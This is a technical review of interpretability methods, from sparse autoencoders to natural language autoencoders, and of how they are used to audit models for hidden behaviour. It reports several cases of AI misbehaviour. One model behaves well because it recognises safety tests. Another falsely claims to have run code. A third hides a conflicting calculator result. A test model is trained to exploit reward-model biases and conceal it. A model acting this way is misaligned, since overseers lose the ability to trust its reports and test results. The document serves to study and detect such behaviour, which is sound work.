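Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the company's report on how it tested the model, describes what Anthropic believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. One worry was that the model might behave well in safety tests only because it recognised them as tests.

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a model partway through its later training, and checked that the SAE also worked on other versions of the model. They looked for the latents whose activity had increased most between an early version and the final one. A latent for "fake or suspicious content" was among the top five on each of four sets of prompts that tempt the model to do something wrong. For one set, they measured activity only on the prompts, so that increase couldn't have come from the model writing that the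 situation looked fake.

The researchers still had to decide which latents to pursue. The same top-ten lists included latents for JavaScript code, word fragments and colons in data files. On prompts about financial crime, the largest increase was in a latent for sexual roleplay. The researchers chose four latents that seemed related to recognising a test, and later added six found by other means.

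Next, they inhibited these latents one at a time by steering the model away from their directions. They did the same with four vectors made without an SAE. One of these was the model's activation on "The following is a fictional scenario" minus its activation on "The following is a real scenario".

| Test | Model said it was a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, one vector inhibited |
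|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios similar to those used in training (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first test, inhibiting any of the vectors made the model mention being tested less often, and inhibiting some of them also led to misaligned actions. Inhibiting ten random latents at the same strength had less effect on how often the model mentioned being tested and never led to a misaligned action. This makes it less likely that any strong disturbance would have had the same result. But random latents are a weak control, because many latents barely affect a model's output, as the steering experiments in the previous section showed. Latents that strongly affect the output but have no connection to tests would have been a stronger control.

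On research sabotage, "a few per cent" means one or a few cases out of 50, which could easily be chance. Even the highest rate on the first test was below the 11% that the older Claude Sonnet 4 reached without steering. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained some, but not all, of the new model's good behaviour.

In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, the strongest effects were much larger than those of random latents. In one scenario, the model had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". Normally it left the data alone. When the researchers inhibited the "fake or suspicious content" latent, it used the data and wrote that this violated the policy. The vector for fictional versus real scenarios also increased several kinds of bad behaviour, so an SAE wasn't necessary for such experiments. The researchers didn't set all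 the vectors to the same length, so it isn't clear which kind works better.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said outright that it was being tested, and did so more often as training went on. This was enough to raise the suspicion that it recognized tests, without an SAE. The SAE added evidence that the model recognized them even when it didn't say so. Anthropic got a similar hint without an SAE by exaggerating the differences between two models' output probabilities. The exaggerated version sometimes called a scenario a test when the ordinary model hadn't.

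The researchers also checked whether the latents predicted the model's behaviour when it was not steered. They took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of the four original latents predicted which responses were misaligned only slightly better than chance. This suggests that the latents account for little of the variation between responses.

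The comparison of latents showed no increase in any latent for deception or secrecy. Anthropic treated this as weak reassurance and called the experiments "far from airtight".

### From latents to written descriptions

Anthropic was still using SAEs in its assessments in February 2026. It applied them to Claude Opus 4.6, along with attribution graphs, which trace how internal components influence an answer, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

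In April, Anthropic released the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on this work, the researchers applied an SAE to a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which latents mattered most. The latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". A label alone doesn't show why a latent is active. The "strategic manipulation" latent may be active because the model is planning to manipulate someone, reading about manipulation, or deciding against it.

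By September, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) had replaced SAEs as Anthropic's main tool for these investigations. An NLA turns an activation into a written description. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 bases its analysis of the model's internals on NLAs, as the card for Claude Opus 5 had done. A Claude model reads transcripts flagged by Anthropic's monitoring, uses the NLA to look for thoughts the model under study didn't express, and groups its findings for people to review. The section on this analysis doesn't mention SAEs.

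In one of these transcripts, the model wrote new strategies for a browser game and reported that one had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The NLA's descriptions of the activations at that point included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". A careful reader could have spotted the false claim from the transcript alone, but the NLA's description, if accurate, is evidence that the model internally represented the claim as false.

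The change of tool makes sense for this job because a written description can cover a whole situation, while someone using an SAE has to piece it together from dozens of short labels. But the 2025 audit also tried to measure how much awareness of tests changed the model's behaviour, and that kind of measurement is easy to neglect when the main output is text. In November, cheema (2026) criticised the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on this point in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools had linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but cheema found little or no estimate of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or whether the behaviour had become better or worse.

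### How far to trust the cases

There are only a few of these investigations, and the people who ran them chose which to publish. An SAE search that finds nothing rarely makes a good paper, so nobody knows how often such searches fail. SAEs would be very useful if three published successes came from five attempts, but much less useful if they came from a hundred.

The choice of latents within a case can also favour an appealing explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a follow-up to the persona study, takes the 200 latents per subject whose activity increased most and the 200 whose activity decreased most. The researchers then choose among them by hand, prioritising those whose descriptions mention things like jailbreaks, toxic content, deception or sarcasm. This is a sensible way to find a persona latent, but it makes them less likely to find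 an unexpected cause. Steering can confirm that the chosen latents have an effect without showing that they are the best explanation.

Most of the cases also lack a useful control group. In the best control, some investigators would have an SAE and others would have the same model, data and time without one. Some of the models should have nothing wrong with them, to show how often an SAE leads people to a problem that isn't there. The investigators without an SAE should be free to use the model's own neurons, since neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in Shone and Dunlap's work. A later auditing test compared investigators with different tools, but its main purpose was to evaluate NLAs.

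Outsiders can't repeat the work on GPT-4o or Claude because they don't have the models' weights, so they can only check how well the companies document it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are, but doesn't evaluate the models themselves.

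Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used a public SAE from Goodfire to study how Llama 3.1 8B handles typos. Typos in 5% of the words lowered the model's accuracy on a broad exam from 66.7% to 51.0%. As they added more typos, accuracy kept falling and more latents became active. They interpret the extra latents as spurious concepts that may distract the model.

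Tokenization could be a simpler explanation. A typo often splits a word into several unusual tokens, and more tokens can activate more latents even if the model isn't confused. Suresh and colleagues avoided this problem in a small model they trained to read text one character at a time. Typos in every word still increased the number of active latents by nearly 30%. For Llama, a researcher could compare texts with the same number of tokens, and could also check whether the model's prediction loss provides the same warning signal without an SAE.

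Barez and colleagues say in their survey that it isn't clear whether current methods of this kind can catch the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. The published cases don't settle this. In the persona study and the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, the model's behaviour had already suggested the problem, and in the auditing game, the teams that succeeded could also read the training data.

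## Newer models of activations measured against sparse autoencoders

The written descriptions that replaced SAE latents in Anthropic's audits come from one of several newer kinds of activation model. Other kinds imitate an MLP, generate activations from noise, or write text that produces a chosen activation. Nearly all the researchers who built these models used an SAE in their experiments. They compared their model with it, tried to repair it, or used it as a source of test cases, and a good result means something different in each case.

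### Transcoders

Unlike an SAE, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, through a wide layer with only a few active latents. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared the two on the MLPs of four small language models. For each language model, both kinds had TopK latents, the same width and the same 8 billion tokens of training data. The best transcoders also had a direct linear path from input to output, called a skip connection:

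output ≈ W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

Here x is the MLP's input. The matrix W_skip can reproduce whatever part of the MLP's behaviour is linear, which leaves the latents free for the rest. These are the results with 32 active latents:

| Language model | Detection score, SAE | Detection score, skip transcoder | Rise in loss, SAE | Rise in loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
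| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

This comparison is fair for MLPs. On loss it even favours the SAE, which receives the output it has to reproduce, while the transcoder has to predict that output from the input. But the improvements in descriptions and loss have different sources. On Pythia-160M, a transcoder without the skip connection had much better descriptions than the SAE (78.7% on detection), but it raised the loss by 1.23%, more than the SAE did. Adding the skip connection lowered the loss, but the connection is a dense matrix that Paulo and colleagues left for others to interpret. It resembles the dense channel that Deng and colleagues added to an SAE.

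The results don't apply to the residual stream, because all the SAEs were trained on MLP outputs. Paulo and colleagues point out that adding the identity matrix to W_skip would turn a skip transcoder into a model of the stream, but everything from earlier layers would then go through the skip connection, and the latents would still describe only what one MLP adds. The researchers also couldn't adapt SAEBench's unlearning and concept-removal tests, which need latents that hold all the information at a token. On sparse probing and absorption, transcoders and SAEs did about equally well.

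Paulo and colleagues recommend transcoders over residual-stream SAEs for studying several layers, partly because SAEs on neighbouring layers learn much the same latents. Research on circuits has largely adopted transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK*, from November 2026, compares four transcoder designs on Qwen3-8B and doesn't include an SAE. Among the designs that can run on a single token, the best leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, with 360 active latents per token across 36 layers.

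### A diffusion model of activations

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), a diffusion model that learns which activations a language model tends to produce. Diffusion models are also behind many image generators. Unlike a transcoder, GLP has no dictionary, and it does not assume that activations are sums of directions or that only a few features are present at a time.

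Before training, the researchers rescale each coordinate of the activations to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At each training step they take an activation z₀, draw a vector of random noise ε and a random number t between 0 and 1, and mix the two vectors:

z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε

The network receives only the mixture and t. It has to predict the velocity, which is how the mixture changes as t rises:

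u = ε − z₀

The loss is the squared error of this prediction. Suppose the activation is (2, 0), the noise is (0, 1) and t is 0.25. The mixture is then (1.5, 0.25) and the velocity is (−2, 1). Subtracting a quarter of the velocity from the mixture gives (2, 0), the original activation.

Many pairs of activation and noise give the same mixture, so the network can't recover the exact velocity. The prediction with the lowest average error is the mean velocity over those pairs, weighted by how likely each is. To make this prediction, the network has to learn which activations are common and which are rare.

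To generate a new activation, the researchers start from pure noise at t = 1 and take many small steps towards t = 0:

z_t′ = z_t + û (t′ − t)

Here û is the predicted velocity and t′ is slightly smaller than t. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, samples for Llama 8B became hard to distinguish from real activations after about 20 steps.

GLP is a stack of MLP layers without attention, so, like an SAE, it handles one token at a time. Luo and colleagues trained one GLP on a billion activations from the middle layer of Llama 8B, and others on activations from Llama 1B. They compared the Llama 8B GLP with a public SAE from Llama Scope that has 131,072 latents, and the Llama 1B GLPs with an SAE that has 16,384.

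One check was the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors. For Llama 8B, the distance from real activations was 5.93 for activations that GLP generated from noise and 6.91 for the SAE's reconstructions. Sampling error alone accounts for 2.60. GLP's lead is impressive because the SAE started from real activations. But an SAE is trained only to get close to each activation, which it can do while leaving out much of the variance, and the Fréchet distance penalises this directly.

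### Reconstruction from a half-noised activation

The difference was bigger when the researchers put reconstructions back into Llama 8B. The substitution loss was 0.198 for the SAE and 0.051 for GLP. On the chat version of the model, which neither had been trained on, the losses were 0.222 and 0.086.

GLP has no encoder or decoder, so the researchers had to define what "reconstruction" means for it. They mixed each real activation with an equal part of noise (t = 0.5) and had GLP remove the noise in 20 steps. They regard the noise as a bottleneck comparable to the SAE's limit on active latents.

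The noise limits how much information GLP receives about an activation, but the comparison didn't match this limit to the SAE's. At t = 0.5, each coordinate has equal amounts of signal and noise, so it carries at most half a bit of information, or 2,048 bits across Llama 8B's 4,096 coordinates. An SAE with 50 active latents needs at most 17 bits to specify each one, or 850 bits in total, plus the bits for their values. Both figures are upper limits, and the coordinates of an activation are correlated, so GLP didn't necessarily receive more information, but the noise isn't obviously the tighter limit.

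The score also depends heavily on t. At t = 0, GLP would return the activation unchanged, so its substitution loss would be zero even if it had learned nothing. A fair test would vary GLP's noise level and the sparse autoencoder's L0, then compare the two curves. It would also include a simple linear denoiser to show how much of the result requires a diffusion model.

An SAE's reconstruction comes with a list of the latents that went into it, but GLP provides no such explanation. The result shows that an activation model can preserve the language model's predictions much better than this SAE does, but not that the preserved information is easier to interpret.

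### Single units as probes

Researchers could try to interpret the neurons in GLP's own MLP layers. Luo and colleagues tested these neurons on the 113 classification datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had used. For each dataset, they used the training data to shortlist 512 neurons, fitted a probe to each one, picked the best on validation data and reported its AUC on test data. They evaluated three alternatives the same way.

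| Unit | AUC, Llama 1B | AUC, Llama 8B | Units available, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | 0.70 | 0.76 | 131,072 |
| Coordinate of the residual stream | 0.77 | 0.77 | 4,096 |
| MLP neuron | 0.79 | 0.82 | 14,336 |
| GLP neuron | 0.84 | 0.87 | 98,304 |

This comparison is better than the one on substitution loss. The SAE and GLP read the same activations, the separate test data prevent chance matches from counting, and for Llama 8B the SAE had more units to choose from than GLP.

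The main remaining difference between GLP and the SAE was size. For Llama 8B, GLP had 3.4 billion parameters and the SAE had 1.0 billion. For Llama 1B, GLP had 3.3 billion, about three times as many as Llama 1B itself, and the SAE had 0.1 billion. A larger SAE might have done better, but size can't fully explain its low score, because the language model's own MLP neurons also beat it with no extra parameters.

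Single coordinates of the residual stream did as well as SAE latents on Llama 8B and better on Llama 1B. This is surprising if coordinates have no particular meaning, and it makes the SAE a weak baseline for this test. MLP neurons are a more informative comparison. On Llama 8B, GLP leads them by 0.05, compared with 0.11 for the SAE, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.84 to 0.89 for GLP and 0.80 to 0.85 for the neurons).

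When probes could use every unit at once, GLP, the raw activations and the MLP neurons all scored 0.94 on Llama 8B, and the SAE scored 0.90. GLP therefore gathers information about the concepts from many coordinates into single units without adding any, while the SAE loses some of it.

A GLP with random weights would have been a useful control, since Korznikov and colleagues found that a random encoder can get a fairly good probing score. There is indirect evidence that training matters, however. For Llama 1B, the researchers trained GLPs of four sizes and fitted their loss with

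loss = 0.52 + 435.1 × C^(−0.169)

where C is the training compute. By this formula, every 60-fold increase in compute halves the distance to the floor of 0.52. The one-unit probe scores rose along with it and hadn't levelled off. SAEs lack such a convenient guide, as the SAEBench results showed.

GLP's neurons are harder to steer with than latents, because a latent comes with a steering direction and a neuron deep inside GLP doesn't. The evidence that these neurons have clear meanings is also thin so far. It consists of the top three passages for a few neurons that probing had already picked out. One of these neurons had an AUC of 0.99 for whether an athlete plays baseball, and its top passages were all about baseball.

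### Repairing SAE steering

Luo and colleagues also used GLP to improve an SAE. A steered activation may be unlike anything the language model normally produces, so after adding the steering vector, they mixed the result half and half with noise and used GLP to remove the noise. This should make the activation more realistic while keeping most of the intended change.

GLP was tested on steering with 500 randomly chosen latents from the Llama Scope SAE, using ten steering strengths and five requests per latent. A judge model rated how well the outputs matched the latent's description and how fluent they were. At a given level of fluency, the outputs matched the description better with GLP than without it. For a latent about scientific testing methods, ordinary steering made the model repeat "the determination of the method" over and over, while steering with GLP produced a grammatical sentence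 about official testing methods.

This means some of the steering failures in AxBench happen because the steered activation is unrealistic, even though the direction is reasonable. Giglemiani and colleagues' experiments with synthetic activations suggested the same thing. However, GLP also improved steering with difference in means and persona vectors, so the problem isn't specific to SAEs. Even with GLP, the SAE was not a good steering method. In one published set of examples, GLP raised the average fluency score from 0.56 to 0.65 out of 2.

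### Describing an activation in English

Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) has an encoder and a decoder that together reproduce an activation, but its encoder outputs a paragraph of English instead of a list of latent values. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs from two modified copies of the language model under study.

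The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one token's embedding, and writes up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original activation.

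Untrained copies write nonsense because they have never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore start with supervised training. They cut off texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model might be "thinking about" there. They then train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. At this stage the NLA typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance.

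After that, the two copies train together on reconstruction alone. The reconstructor learns by regression, much like an SAE's decoder. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its output is made of separate words, and gradients can't pass back through the choice of a word. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and those with lower reconstruction error get higher rewards. Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The average is 0.4, so training makes the last description more likely and the first less likely. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its style at the start of this stage.

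The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The researchers first scaled all activations to the same length, so this range isn't comparable with most published figures for SAEs. They also didn't directly compare how well NLAs and SAEs reconstruct activations.

The reward doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments without the supervised start, some verbalisers began to write garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

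In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

### An auditing contest between NLAs and SAEs

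The most direct comparison with an SAE is a new version of Anthropic's auditing game. The target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model, with different tools in different runs. The agent won if it established that the model had learned that these behaviours were reward-model biases.

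According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs found latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

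The researchers matched the NLA and the SAE well, training both on the same layer and on general text that didn't include the invented documents. This made the test harder for the SAE than an earlier Anthropic experiment, where agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data. But training on general text is also more realistic, since an auditor may not know which data matter.

The starting points were less equal, because the SAE had to learn everything from general text, while both halves of the NLA began as copies of the target model, which had been trained on the documents. The NLA could therefore have named the Oxford study from knowledge already in its weights, with the activation serving only as a cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the NLA's starting weights contain implicit knowledge of the documents. Feeding the same verbaliser activations from an unmodified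 Haiku 3.5 would help to show whether the information came from the verbaliser's weights or from the activation. The distinction matters a great deal for the claim that the NLA decoded the motive from the activation, but it may not matter to an auditor, because anyone auditing their own model can also start from a copy of it.

Two other choices probably helped the NLA. The researchers trained it just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Text from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor who didn't know where to look could have missed the answer. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which had counted for too little under the earlier rules. This change seems reasonable and also applied to SAEs, but an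 NLA is more likely to produce a sentence that meets the new rule.

When agents had access to all the training data, they again won more often with an NLA, and SAEs again didn't help. When the agents could search only the first stage of the data, which contained the invented documents, they did well by searching for "reward model" and the NLA added nothing. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of individual behaviours agents found. A success rate of 15% means the agent failed in at least 85% of its investigations.

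### Invented details and cost

NLA descriptions sometimes include invented details. One description of a couplet about a rabbit included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general subject of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming a finding by other means before relying on it.

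The label on an SAE latent can be misleading, but it is fixed, so a researcher can test it on new text and then rely on it as far as the results support it. An NLA generates a new description each time, and each description would need its own test.

The NLA also takes much more compute than an SAE. For Gemma 3 27B, its reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours, for one layer. Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens of output, and the researchers consider much longer transcripts impractical. An SAE needs only one pass through two layers per token, so it could still be the better choice for monitoring large amounts of text.

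### Do the descriptions explain anything?

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to the training target itself. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that says what the activation does. Suppose an NLA generates a description in which a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be enough for the reconstructor to locate the activation. The claim about bad news could then be false or missing without reducing the reward. If the claim does affect the reconstruction, it is rewarded for moving the vector closer to the target, whether or not it is true.

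Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the truth of a description's claims affects reconstruction. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one, though the trend was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that all the deleted claims were about the text and none were about the model's reasoning. They also point out that false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. We would expect this pattern if reconstruction depends on how close the claims are to the text and true claims are, on average, the closest.

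Their logic is sound, but there is evidence for NLAs besides the reconstruction score. Researchers can edit a description, reconstruct activations from both versions, and steer the model with the difference. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the related words in descriptions of the couplet, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its rhyme about half the time. The auditing game also had a known answer that didn't depend on reconstruction.

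Šekrst and Geld accept that such checks are valuable, and propose editing and steering as a routine test of claims about what an activation does. Their stronger point is that these checks are unavailable where people most want to use NLAs. For example, nobody can look up whether a production model believed it was being tested. The available experiments show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but that state could represent how artificial the prompt looks rather than a belief.

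The same criticism applies in part to SAEs, whose labels can also be wrong about what a latent does. But an SAE latent is a simple function of the activation that anyone can recompute, and its label is a separate hypothesis added afterwards. An NLA combines the reading of the activation and the hypothesis about it in one fluent paragraph.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that verbalisers respond to the activation itself. They tested four public NLAs on vector arithmetic like "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the word's own position, descriptions of the combined vector named the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. The rate was still 77% to 82% in cases where descriptions of the third word's activation alone never mentioned that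 fourth word.

They then used models that had been fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The NLAs came from the original models, so the secret wasn't stored in the verbaliser's weights as it may have been in the auditing game. The NLAs recovered the word for most of the fine-tuned models from the difference between their activations and those of the original models. However, Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLAs applied to models with emergent misalignment beat a method that uses only the model's outputs but didn't match the best methods for comparing two models.

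### Writing text to fit a direction

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to take a direction and write text that activates it. They call this a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel, or MAEM. This avoids relying on unreliable descriptions, because a researcher can check the text by running it through the original model and measuring how strongly it activates the direction.

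The score for a direction v and a text x is the highest cosine similarity at any token:

score = max over t of cos(v, hₜ(x))

Here hₜ(x) is the original model's activation at token t. The MAEM starts as a copy of that model, Qwen3.6-27B, and receives the direction in its early layers. It trains first on pairs of directions and matching texts, then by reinforcement learning, with the score over the last 16 tokens it writes as the reward. No other model judges the text, and nobody has to supply labels.

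To test the MAEM on an SAE, De Schamphelaere and colleagues took 512 of the roughly 131,000 latents in a BatchTopK SAE. They gave the MAEM each latent's encoder weights, because these determine when the latent is active. With eight attempts per latent, the MAEM activated 89% of them. For about 30%, its best text produced a higher activation than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens. It failed on 6.5% of the latents even after 64 attempts. Failures were most common for rare latents and for those that depend on position or layout. The MAEM failed on 29% of latents for lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of latents for topics.

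These latents weren't in the MAEM's training data, but half of its reinforcement learning used directions from a larger SAE. Dictionaries trained separately on the same layer tend to share many latents, as the retraining experiments showed, so some of the test latents were probably similar to directions in the training set. The figure may therefore be lower than 89% for directions that don't come from an SAE.

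The corpus was also small. In a test with ordinary activations, the best passage in the corpus reached an average similarity of 0.60, while a single text from the MAEM reached 0.80. In a similar test, each doubling of the corpus added about 0.025 to the similarity. If that continued, a corpus of about 2.5 billion tokens would close the gap. Google DeepMind used more text than that to train each SAE in Gemma Scope. Still, using a trained MAEM is far more convenient than searching that much text for every new direction.

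High activations didn't lead to better descriptions of the latents. When another language model described latents from the MAEM's texts, its descriptions identified only 38% of the passages that activated the latent, compared with 71% when it worked from passages in the corpus. The descriptions based on the MAEM's texts were better at ruling out passages that didn't activate the latent. The likely reason is that the MAEM's texts resemble one another, since its reward depends on finding one strong example rather than covering the latent's whole range. EleutherAI's descriptions had a similar fault in 2024 when it used only the strongest examples.

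The MAEM did better with steering vectors, which it hadn't trained on. A judge model read eight of its texts and chose the vector's concept from ten candidates. The judge was right for 95.8% of 334 AxBench concepts, compared with 92.8% for an NLA and 61.4% for corpus passages. The difference between the MAEM and the NLA wasn't statistically significant. The NLA was clearly better at naming an unstated step in a factual question, such as the person or place that links the question to its answer, with 81.5% of questions correct compared with 50.0% for the MAEM.

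### What is left of the SAE as a reference

SAEs have become fairly easy to beat, so comparisons with the other baselines in the same experiment are better evidence than a win over an SAE. The stronger baseline was MLP neurons for GLP, and plain text search for the NLA when the auditor had the right documents. A paper that reports only a win over an SAE doesn't show whether a method with no training would also have beaten the SAE.

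The case for using an SAE is stronger when it serves as an independent check. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph built on SAE latents supported this, with one latent for numbers ending in 91 and another for those ending in 92. The researchers also found that SAE latents generally matched the NLA's descriptions, though this was hard to measure because the descriptions were more specific. Such agreement is better evidence about a text's themes than about the model's reasoning, since both methods could agree on what a text is about and still be wrong about how the model uses it.

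GLP's repair of SAE steering works only if the SAE's directions are useful to begin with, so its success is mild evidence that they are. The MAEM experiment doesn't depend on this. A latent makes a good test case because it has a known direction and a threshold that determines whether a text activates it, and even a meaningless latent would have both. SAEs can therefore still supply test cases even if their features turn out not to be meaningful.

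De Schamphelaere and colleagues had an SAE for the right layer but didn't include it when they compared ways to identify steering vectors. They could have looked up the latents whose decoder directions are closest to each steering vector and read those latents' labels. This would have taken almost no work and shown whether the labels of a few latents are enough for a task on which two fine-tuned copies of a 27-billion-parameter model scored above 90%.
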